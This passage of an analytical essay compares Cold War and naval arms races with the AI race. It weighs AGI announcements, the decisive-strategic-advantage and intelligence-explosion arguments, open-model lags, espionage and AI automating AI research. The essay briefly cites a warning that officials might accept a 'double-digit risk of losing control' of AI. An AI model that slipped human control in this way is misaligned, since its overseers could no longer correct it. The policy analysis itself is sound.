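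### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States tried to catch up with a Soviet missile force that did not exist. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site retelling an article from Foreign Policy, reports that in 1957 the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The Air Force based its forecast on what it estimated Soviet factories could produce. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

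The Soviet Union in fact had about four working launch pads for its first ICBM, a huge rocket that took hours to prepare. American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. By September, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

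The United States went on building anyway. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missile programs within months of taking office. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. McNamara admitted that year that American superiority was greater than he had planned and more than the country needed, and said this was because the government had prepared for a larger Soviet build-up than the one that occurred.

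The Soviet Union deployed hundreds of ICBMs during the 1960s, as the Americans had wrongly believed it was doing in 1957, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. The mistaken American belief had helped to produce the race, which is strong evidence for the view that competition leads to more competition. However, the American effort was a response to beliefs about Soviet missiles rather than to the missiles themselves. The first Soviet ICBM flight was a real milestone, but the forecast of 500 missiles did more to raise American spending than the flight could have done alone. The Foreign Policy article suggests that Americans may be making a similar error about China's AI.

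### Where the escalation stopped

The United States did not always respond to Soviet increases by building more warheads. Its stockpile peaked in 1967 and shrank by a quarter over the next 19 years, while the Soviet stockpile grew almost fivefold. The Soviet Union passed the United States in total warheads in the late 1970s, and no president tried to win back the numerical lead.

The Americans kept competing even as their total number of warheads fell. In 1970 they began to deploy a version of the Minuteman with three warheads that could each hit a different target, and submarines soon carried missiles with about ten. The number of warheads on American long-range forces roughly doubled in the 1970s, while the total fell because the services were retiring short-range and air-defence weapons. Engineers also worked on accuracy, since a warhead that lands closer to its target needs less explosive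 power to destroy it. The totals understate the American effort, just as NASA's budget did not reflect how much faster Apollo was moving in its last years.

However, some of the fall came from a real loss of interest. Norris describes an enthusiasm for nuclear weapons that ended in disillusion. Commanders found that the weapons needed special guards and procedures, took money from other equipment and could not be used in practice. The Army eventually gave them up. This loss of interest did not depend on reaching a goal or on what the Soviet Union did.

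The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did not stop the build-up either. For thirteen days the two governments came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both leaders were shaken. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Neither agreement limited the number of weapons, and both sides moved their tests underground. By CNDP's figures, the Soviet stockpile grew from 3,322 warheads in 1962 to 8,339 in 1967. The crisis may even have strengthened Soviet drive, because Moscow had backed down as the weaker side. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, warned an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again.

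Talks to limit the weapons themselves began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union was drawing level in long-range missiles. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty restricting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of missile launchers on each side. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, thought the technology race was heading for stalemate and that only politics offered a way out. *To Arms Control or Not* generalises from this, arguing that a state adding more of the same weapon can believe it will reach the force it wants, but when new inventions keep upsetting the balance, both sides may conclude that neither can win.

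It is less clear that competitive drive fell. The 1972 agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both sides kept adding warheads.

The large cuts came when the political rivalry ended. The United States still had 22,217 warheads in its stockpile when the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989, and 5,113 twenty years later. It stopped producing new warheads in 1990. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of the worldwide decline happened in the 1990s, though officials like to credit recent treaties. Short-range weapons, many of which the two sides had kept for a war in Europe, declined much more sharply than long-range ones, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

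The Soviet economy was also failing, which gave the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a reason to spend less on arms. In 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, he and Reagan had already agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. But neither side had reached a new technical goal that could explain the timing. Each had been able to destroy the other for decades, and they disarmed on a large scale only when they no longer expected to fight.

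Most other nuclear states never joined a race of this size. Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the world had built more than 125,000 warheads, 97% of them American, Soviet or Russian. Britain's arsenal peaked at about 500. These countries more or less aimed for a force big enough to deter an attack, and most stopped at a few hundred weapons or fewer. They could stop there partly because they were not trying to match the superpowers, and Britain and France also had American protection.

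China's nuclear history suggests that a country can be content with a small force for decades and then decide it needs a larger one. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and still had only about 250 warheads in 2013, when Kristensen and Norris expected slow growth. It now has about 620, and in 2022 the American defence department predicted about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. This expansion came without any new technical milestone as obvious as the first bomb.

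### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. If the view of endless rounds is right, the two countries should now start a new build-up. There is little sign of one so far, though only a few months have passed and weapons programmes take years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to the treaty's central limits for as long as the United States did. Those limits allow 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

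Outsiders would find it hard to check. Both governments stopped exchanging publicly available data on their deployed forces in 2023. But in 2026 US Strategic Command published an estimate of the Russian arsenal, about 4,600 warheads, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) then raised its own estimate, largely because of that figure. The increase reflects new information about weapons Russia already had, rather than a reaction to the treaty's end.

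The world's stockpile of usable nuclear warheads was rising before New START expired. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 9,745 at the start of 2026, after nine straight years of growth from a low of 9,272 in 2017. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give the same total and put the latest yearly rise at roughly 130. China, which the treaty never covered, probably accounts for most of the growth since 2017. A race between two countries can wind down while a third starts to build, much as lunar competition returned with a new rival.

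### Two naval races

A leader's milestone can give its rival a better chance of catching up, as happened with battleships before the nuclear age. Germany began building a fleet against Britain under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Its planners assumed that Britain could not concentrate its own large fleet in the North Sea. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain owned most of those older ships, so the new design erased much of its lead, and Germany started laying down dreadnoughts of its own in 1907.

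Britain had a scare similar to the missile gap in 1909, when the Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, and possibly 21. After a public campaign for more dreadnoughts, the government ordered eight in a single year. Germany turned out to have far fewer than the Admiralty had feared.

By 1912 Britain had pulled ahead again and brought many of its ships home. Germany faced France and Russia on land and needed money for its army, so it eased off because winning the naval race would have cost more than it was willing to spend. In February 1913 Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the German fleet, said that he could accept ten battleships for every sixteen British ones. The race had badly damaged relations between Britain and Germany, but its most intense phase was over by the time a crisis in the Balkans led to war eighteen months later.

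The naval race after the First World War ended by agreement. The United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for larger battleships, but none of them could easily afford the competition. Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, some still under construction. In the treaty of February 1922, the three countries agreed to a 5:5:3 ratio in battleship tonnage and a ten-year break from building new battleships. They settled several disputes over China and the Pacific in separate treaties at the same conference.

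The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the countries then competed in building them, much as the superpowers later added warheads to a fixed number of missiles. Further limits followed in 1930. Japan, which by then was expanding in China, announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave the system. The limits lapsed two years later, at about the same time as the political settlement around them ended.

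*To Arms Control or Not* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing another naval race, between Britain and France in the nineteenth century, with the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain and France never negotiated limits, whereas the superpowers negotiated for decades. The study tests whether this difference came from how the rivals compared their forces, how good their intelligence was, or how closely they tied weapons to their wider relations. Only the last explained much. Arms talks gave the superpowers a way to manage their whole relationship, while Britain and France's naval race was largely separate from the rest of their diplomacy. The finding rests on only two cases and is presented as preliminary, but the Washington treaty fits it well.

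### How arms races end

In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington surveyed thirteen arms races, the first beginning in 1840. He concluded that a race can end in war, in a formal or informal agreement, or in victory for one side, which gets and keeps the balance of power it wants until the other gives up. On this account, a technical achievement can end a race only by helping one side win or by leading both to settle.

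Huntington also distinguished races in which each side builds more of the same weapon from races in which the sides compete to invent better ones. He thought the first kind more likely to lead to war, because the growing burden of building more weapons may eventually force one side to choose between fighting and falling behind. In a race of invention, he argued, each major new weapon in effect starts the contest again, and rivals with similar technical skills tend to stay roughly level. This is the clearest early statement of the view that every success starts another round. He was writing when the nuclear race was about a decade old, so he could not know that the Soviet Union would break up after the race ended.

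Later researchers have mostly asked whether arms races end in war, which is easier to count than a gradual loss of drive. In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose test of abnormal military spending Scharre later used, examined 99 serious disputes from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl checked this result in 1983 with different rules for counting races and disputes. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars did not follow one. Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, which greatly increased his count of wars.

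In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl extended the data to 2000 and accounted for whether the countries were long-standing rivals. Arms races raised the risk of war only between such rivals, and more so in the middle and later stages of the rivalry than at the start. This suggests that a race is partly a symptom of a hostile relationship, and that a new weapon matters less once the hostility has ended. Britain and France, for example, each have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other, but neither builds weapons to counter the other.

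## The view that AI development has no finish line

In the nuclear race, each side could tell when the other had tested a bomb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in the AI Snake Oil essay that contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, that AI developers will get no such signal. On this view, developers will keep competing because no event will give the winner a reason to stop or the loser a reason to give up.

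### Recognising AGI afterwards

The argument starts from how people define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by the share of valuable work that AI does better than humans. But that depends partly on how much work employers and governments allow AI to do, so no laboratory test can show whether a model meets the definition. Other definitions depend on what happens inside a system, such as whether it understands cause and effect, which nobody can observe directly. The most common definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model much more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only after seeing its effects on the world.

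Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to come slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to design products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3%. If AI spreads in the same way, a lead of a few months is worth little, and a country gains more by using AI widely than by building the best model first. They concede that AI able to improve itself without limit could have more sudden effects, though they think such AI might arrive well before or well after AGI. They leave out military AI, where competition most resembles the nuclear race.

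People had announced AGI, or something close to it, before 2026. According to Scientific American, Microsoft researchers saw "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4 in 2023. In the spring of 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 qualified as AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

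Brockman was vague about when AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. He later wrote that people might date the new era from "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI.

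Several experts rejected even this loose claim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to test the claim against. Both spoke to Information Age, whose article *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thought Astra met only one or two of the ten conditions in his definition of AGI.

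The test results did not settle the matter. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of game-like environments it has never seen. Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software the testers use to compare companies. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, saw meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

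Narayanan and Kapoor were right that people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived. They also predicted that an announcement would have no practical consequences, which is harder to judge after only five weeks. Nobody seems to have treated Astra as a finish line. Anthropic, Meta and Google updated their leading models the same week, and OpenAI had a successor ready for release but changed its plans because of safety problems.

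But people can attach consequences to a vague milestone. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI could have changed the two companies' rights, whether or not scientists agreed with it. Brockman said that clause no longer applied.

### Rivals who copy

In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line. They are responding to American officials, whose 2025 AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and calls for the United States to win again. They accept that the space race had a clear end, but argue that in military AI each side accumulates dangerous capabilities and can always add more. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening it with annihilation, and that anything less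 would give the leader only a temporary advantage.

They also argue that a leader that speeds up may help its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does more computation on a problem before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, much as Soviet scientists had learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

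Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The o1 case suggests that OpenAI's release sped up DeepSeek, but doesn't prove it. Researchers had long discussed the idea behind o1, and four months is short enough that DeepSeek may already have been working on it. Some technologies are also hard to copy. Leaders in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips, have kept their advantage for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, while AI methods spread through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs. That is a good reason to expect methods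 to spread, but developers also need advanced chips, which don't spread so easily.

Copying by rivals can strengthen or weaken a leader's drive. A leader that expects rivals to catch up within months must keep working to stay ahead. But it also earns less from each advance, because others soon share the benefit, and it may decide that the next one isn't worth the cost. Arbel and Tokson warn against investing too much in a lead that rivals can take away. They show that a lead may not last, but not that competitors will always want one.

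### Huang's infinite race

Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks the race has no end. On 30 April 2025 he told reporters in Washington that China was close behind the United States and that "this is a long-term, infinite race" (Cove, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*). On Joe Rogan's podcast that December, he said that "we've always been in a tech race with someone" and that he expected AI to improve in waves that people barely notice at the time, according to a CoinDesk story reposted on MEXC.

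Nvidia makes money as long as this race continues, because developers train and run their models on its chips. On the same day that Huang spoke in April, he also urged President Trump to change the rules on AI chip exports, according to King and Hordern (2025) in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*. If no single breakthrough can decide the race, selling chips abroad looks less dangerous.

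In November 2025 Huang said that "China is going to win the AI race", then added that it was vital for America to win. TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* notes that he had repeatedly asked Washington to relax its export limits, arguing that they only helped China develop its own technology. His prediction conflicts with his claim that the race is infinite, since an infinite race has no winner, but both statements supported the case for selling more chips. Huang may still be right that the race has no end, but his opinion adds little to the evidence for it.

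### Who needs the best model

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, also concludes that AI development has no finish line. In a September 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who'll win AI race?*, he said there was "no such thing as winning the race" and that he expected "constantly racing".

Furman then asked whether AI companies might be building something like a car whose top speed keeps rising, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. A racing driver would want the fastest one, but most people would not care whether their car could do 100 or 500. He suggested that developers may similarly be competing for "a smaller and smaller segment that needs the very best", while everyone else gets by with much weaker models.

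He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may be useless. A defender needs to be better than the attacker, so no fixed level of ability is enough. He also thinks having the best model affects a company's value. For the economy as a whole, he expects the way people use AI at work to matter much more than which country reaches the frontier first.

The race could slow down if the segment that needs the best model becomes too small to pay for it, though Furman does not say that this will happen. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $10 billion on a new model, and 100 million users each pay $200 extra for the year that it stays current, which brings in $20 billion. The next model costs $20 billion, but only 30 million users notice the improvement and pay the extra $200, which brings in $6 billion. The company might build it anyway to stop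 those 30 million from leaving for a rival. If keeping them is worth less than the $14 billion shortfall, the company does better to wait, and its drive falls even though nobody has won and better models are still possible.

The company would still have to compete on price, reliability and customer service. Total spending might not fall even if the effort to build more capable models declined, and that effort is what concerns people who worry about frontier AI development being rushed.

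Ordinary users may already need less than the best models can do. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, says that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics, but that his own bank still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. He says most mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and can use only modest capabilities.

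The benefit of a new model can vary between users. A programmer, for example, may have a good reason to switch to Astra even if an office worker does not. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token, the unit of text it bills for, as it did for the previous model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Astra cost about 75% more per task on tests of general intelligence. On software engineering tests, however, Astra needed only about a third as many tokens, which more than makes up for the higher price.

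The car analogy may underestimate future demand, because a faster car only shortens the same journeys, while a more capable model can do jobs that weaker ones cannot do at all. Customers who see no difference between two chatbots might pay a great deal for a model that could run a month-long project without help. Demand for the best model could therefore shrink for a few years and then grow again.

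Investors may also keep paying for better models when few customers need them. Furman observes that AI companies' valuations and capital expenditure fit a market in which one company takes most of the business. Google and Facebook operated in such markets. People had to join Facebook because their friends were there, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching is fairly easy. Furman predicts that the stock market will fall and the credit system will have trouble if the expected productivity or profits do not appear. Funding for frontier models could then disappear quickly.

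Rajan also lists reasons for racing that do not depend on customers. Many in the industry believe the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The heads of the leading companies also distrust one another with so much power, and Americans fear China will catch up. Rajan doubts anyone could stay ahead for good, but people who believe a permanent lead is possible have a reason to keep building models that hardly anyone else can use.

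He also describes how a shortage of computing power could slow model development. American politicians are calling for a pause on new data centres. In a shortage, he expects investors to make companies use more of their computing power to serve paying customers and less to develop new models. A shortage would raise the price of using AI, while satisfied demand should lower the premium customers pay for the best model. Prices could therefore help to identify which of the two had caused a slowdown.

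### Milestones that leaders believe in

The main reply to the view that AI development has no finish line is that leaders can treat events as victories or defeats even in a contest with no natural endpoint. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AGI will not change the world on any particular day, but a president who thinks a rival has reached it may act that day. That belief could have large effects even if it were wrong, as the mistaken belief in a missile gap did.

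American leaders do speak as though someone will win. Trump said in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it (Fortune, 2026). Some of this may be for show. Furman said the claim that the United States cannot slow down because of China is one part sincerity and "one part convenient rationalization".

People's actions are better evidence than their statements. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, American officials became more worried about AGI and adopted a strategy of stopping China from reaching it first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. ChatGPT was not AGI, and few people claimed it was. Companies react similarly. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Arbel and Tokson accept that belief in a race can help create one through the security dilemma.

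In these cases the perceived milestone made others try harder, but a milestone could also give a leader an excuse to stop. Because AGI has no agreed definition, a government that wanted to save money could claim to have won, and its opponents would struggle to prove otherwise. No major government has done this yet.

Whether coming first matters also depends on how the rivals get along. Sam Roggeveen makes this point in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He is replying to the China analyst Dan Wang, who sees no clear endpoint in AI and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen argues that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but he finds it less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. The same weapon could therefore be a finish line in wartime but only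 one more step in a long peacetime rivalry.

The view that AI development has no finish line would be seriously weakened if spending on frontier models fell for several years after an AGI announcement that most experts and rival companies accepted. Spending would have to fall among both leaders and followers, and the main cause could not be a recession, a chip shortage or new safety rules. Supporters of the view would also have to say in advance what they would accept as AGI. Otherwise they could always reply that the companies had not really built it. Astra's release does not provide this test, because too many people dispute that Astra is AGI.

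## The view that one milestone decides the contest

Even if AI development has no natural finish line, the contest could end suddenly if one side became too powerful for the others to oppose. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*).

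Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the idea to the United States and China in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else, and that the United States must lead. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

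### From automated research to dominance

The argument starts with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. A company with one such system could copy it and soon run many, limited mainly by how many chips it had. These systems would build better systems, which would do the research faster still. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

Rendall and colleagues take the loop seriously, though they think that racing for such a prize would be a grave mistake. They add that the loop could also run through hardware, if AI helped to design better chips and manufacture more of them. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These answers are guesses about something nobody has observed, but they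 show that many experts find the idea plausible.

The next step in the argument is that faster research leads to military power. Aschenbrenner compares the potential advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If automated research packed decades of military progress into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, because the leader's systems could be far beyond human ability when the follower's had only reached it.

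Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out China's main protection. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The leader's economy might also grow by tens of percent a year, so the follower could not catch up by spending more.

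If leaders believe that one milestone decides the contest, competitive drive should rise as it approaches, since they could lose everything through a delay of a few months. Effort should keep rising until somebody wins, whereas NASA's budget was already falling well before the Moon landing. Willingness to accept danger should rise too. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-year lead could use some of it for safety, while one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

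The contest would then end because the leader dominated its rivals, because they surrendered, or because sabotage or war stopped someone's programme. A dominated country might badly want to compete but be unable to, unlike the United States after Apollo, which could have kept flying to the Moon and chose not to. A follower could also give up earlier, without being dominated, because catching up looked hopeless, which economists call the discouragement effect.

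### What a six-month lead is worth

The argument depends on what happens to a lead once research speeds up. Suppose the leader reaches the milestone six months before the follower, and one unit of capability is what each side now achieves in a month. The table shows the capability gap under four assumptions.

| Months after the leader's milestone | Neither side speeds up | Only the leader's rate doubles | Each side's rate doubles at its own milestone | Each side's rate doubles at its own milestone and every six months afterwards |
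|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 96 |

If only the leader speeds up, the follower is 15 months behind after two years and still falling further behind. In the last two columns, the follower stays exactly six months behind, but the leader can do much more in those six months than before. A single doubling of research speed widens the gap in progress once, and then the gap stops growing. An intelligence explosion in Aschenbrenner's sense requires something like the last column, where research keeps getting faster.

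Even there, the follower needs only six months to get everything the leader has now. The lead decides the contest only if the leader uses those six months to disarm the follower or stop its research. Selling better software during that time would make the leader a lot of money but would not remove its rival.

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, has modelled when early leads grow and when they fade. He tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware. Imitation shrinks these gaps. But a country that uses AI more widely learns more about improving it and earns extra income, which it can spend on chips and data centres.

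A lead can therefore grow even when rivals copy. In a simplified example, suppose that each year copying removes 20% of both the quality gap and the usage gap, but each gap also adds 30% of its size to the other. If both gaps start at 10, each loses 2 and gains 3 in the first year, so both rise to 11. If each added only 10% to the other, both would fall to 9.

Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of such numbers. Some produced convergence and others a runaway lead. In extreme cases, the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's. An intelligence explosion was enough to cause a runaway lead but was not necessary. A follower that acted while the gap was small did much better than one that waited, and could do little once an intelligence explosion was under way. That gives followers a reason to try hardest early on. But the model assumes that AI can replace all human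 labour and that its owners can control it, and nobody knows which of the simulated numbers are realistic, so the simulations show only that a lasting lead is possible.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage could arise even if AI progress is gradual. He was answering the objection that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, spread among many projects that trade with and steal from one another. In that case, someone would always be close behind the leader, and coalitions would form against it. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

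### How long AI leads have lasted

Most of the data on AI leads compares closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* in October 2025 that the best open models trailed closed models by about three months on average. It later found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

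The change from three months to four is too small to show that leads are getting longer, because individual scores are uncertain by several points. For example, Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159.

Other tests show longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the private results probably deserve more weight.

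How the gap is measured also matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the time since a closed model first reached an open model's current score. In June 2026 the open GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4 months is the time open developers took to reach the older score, so it doesn't show how long they will need to reach 60.

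Open developers have caught up faster over a longer period. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open model to match GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 405B, came more than a year after it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

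First place changes hands even faster than these lags suggest. Epoch AI's figures show 17 changes in the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. A developer that loses first place may be only slightly behind, so these changes do not mean that anyone closed a large gap in seven weeks. American companies held all the top scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. The American lead over China has lasted much longer than individual companies' leads, and Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about countries.

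Supporters of the argument can reply that people did most of the research when all these lags occurred. As the table shows, a rival could remain four months behind while four months of research came to produce as much progress as years do at today's pace. The reply is sound, but it leaves the argument with little direct evidence. Past lags show that leads have not been decisive so far, but not whether automated research would change that.

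### Copying, theft and chips

Rivals learn from a leader's released models, through distillation or by seeing what is possible. A leader that expected a decisive advantage could stop this by keeping its best systems for its own use. It would lose a few months of sales, but the advantage would supposedly be worth far more.

Secrecy would not prevent theft. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily steal the methods behind American models. Worse, they could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. A country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion without training the model, and overtake the leader if it took fewer precautions. He expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June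 2026, but his forecast is hard to check because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

Espionage therefore weakens the claim that a lead will last. Aschenbrenner answered that American companies should tighten their security. If they fail, reaching the milestone first may mostly help the second country reach it too.

A thief would still need chips to run the automated researcher, and with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies. Aschenbrenner doubted that this would hold China back for long. He estimated that a Huawei chip made in China was only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), however, reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times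 as many data centres as China, though the counts vary and don't measure the size of each centre.

Bauschard also asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and better robots. Drones need minerals, components, trained engineers and supply lines as well as software. He argues that an advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and that first place on a general ranking does not establish this.

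### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The first steps of the argument are easier to check than the last. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings.

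OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

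A company's share of AI-written code measures how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Writing code ten times faster may save researchers little time if they must still wait for experiments to run, or for enough chips to run them on.

Model progress is a more direct indication. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. That is far from a doubling of the pace, and larger investments could explain the increase. But if later points on the index are harder to gain than earlier ones, a steady rise could hide some acceleration. The evidence so far shows AI doing much more of the work of AI development, but not an intelligence explosion.

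### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

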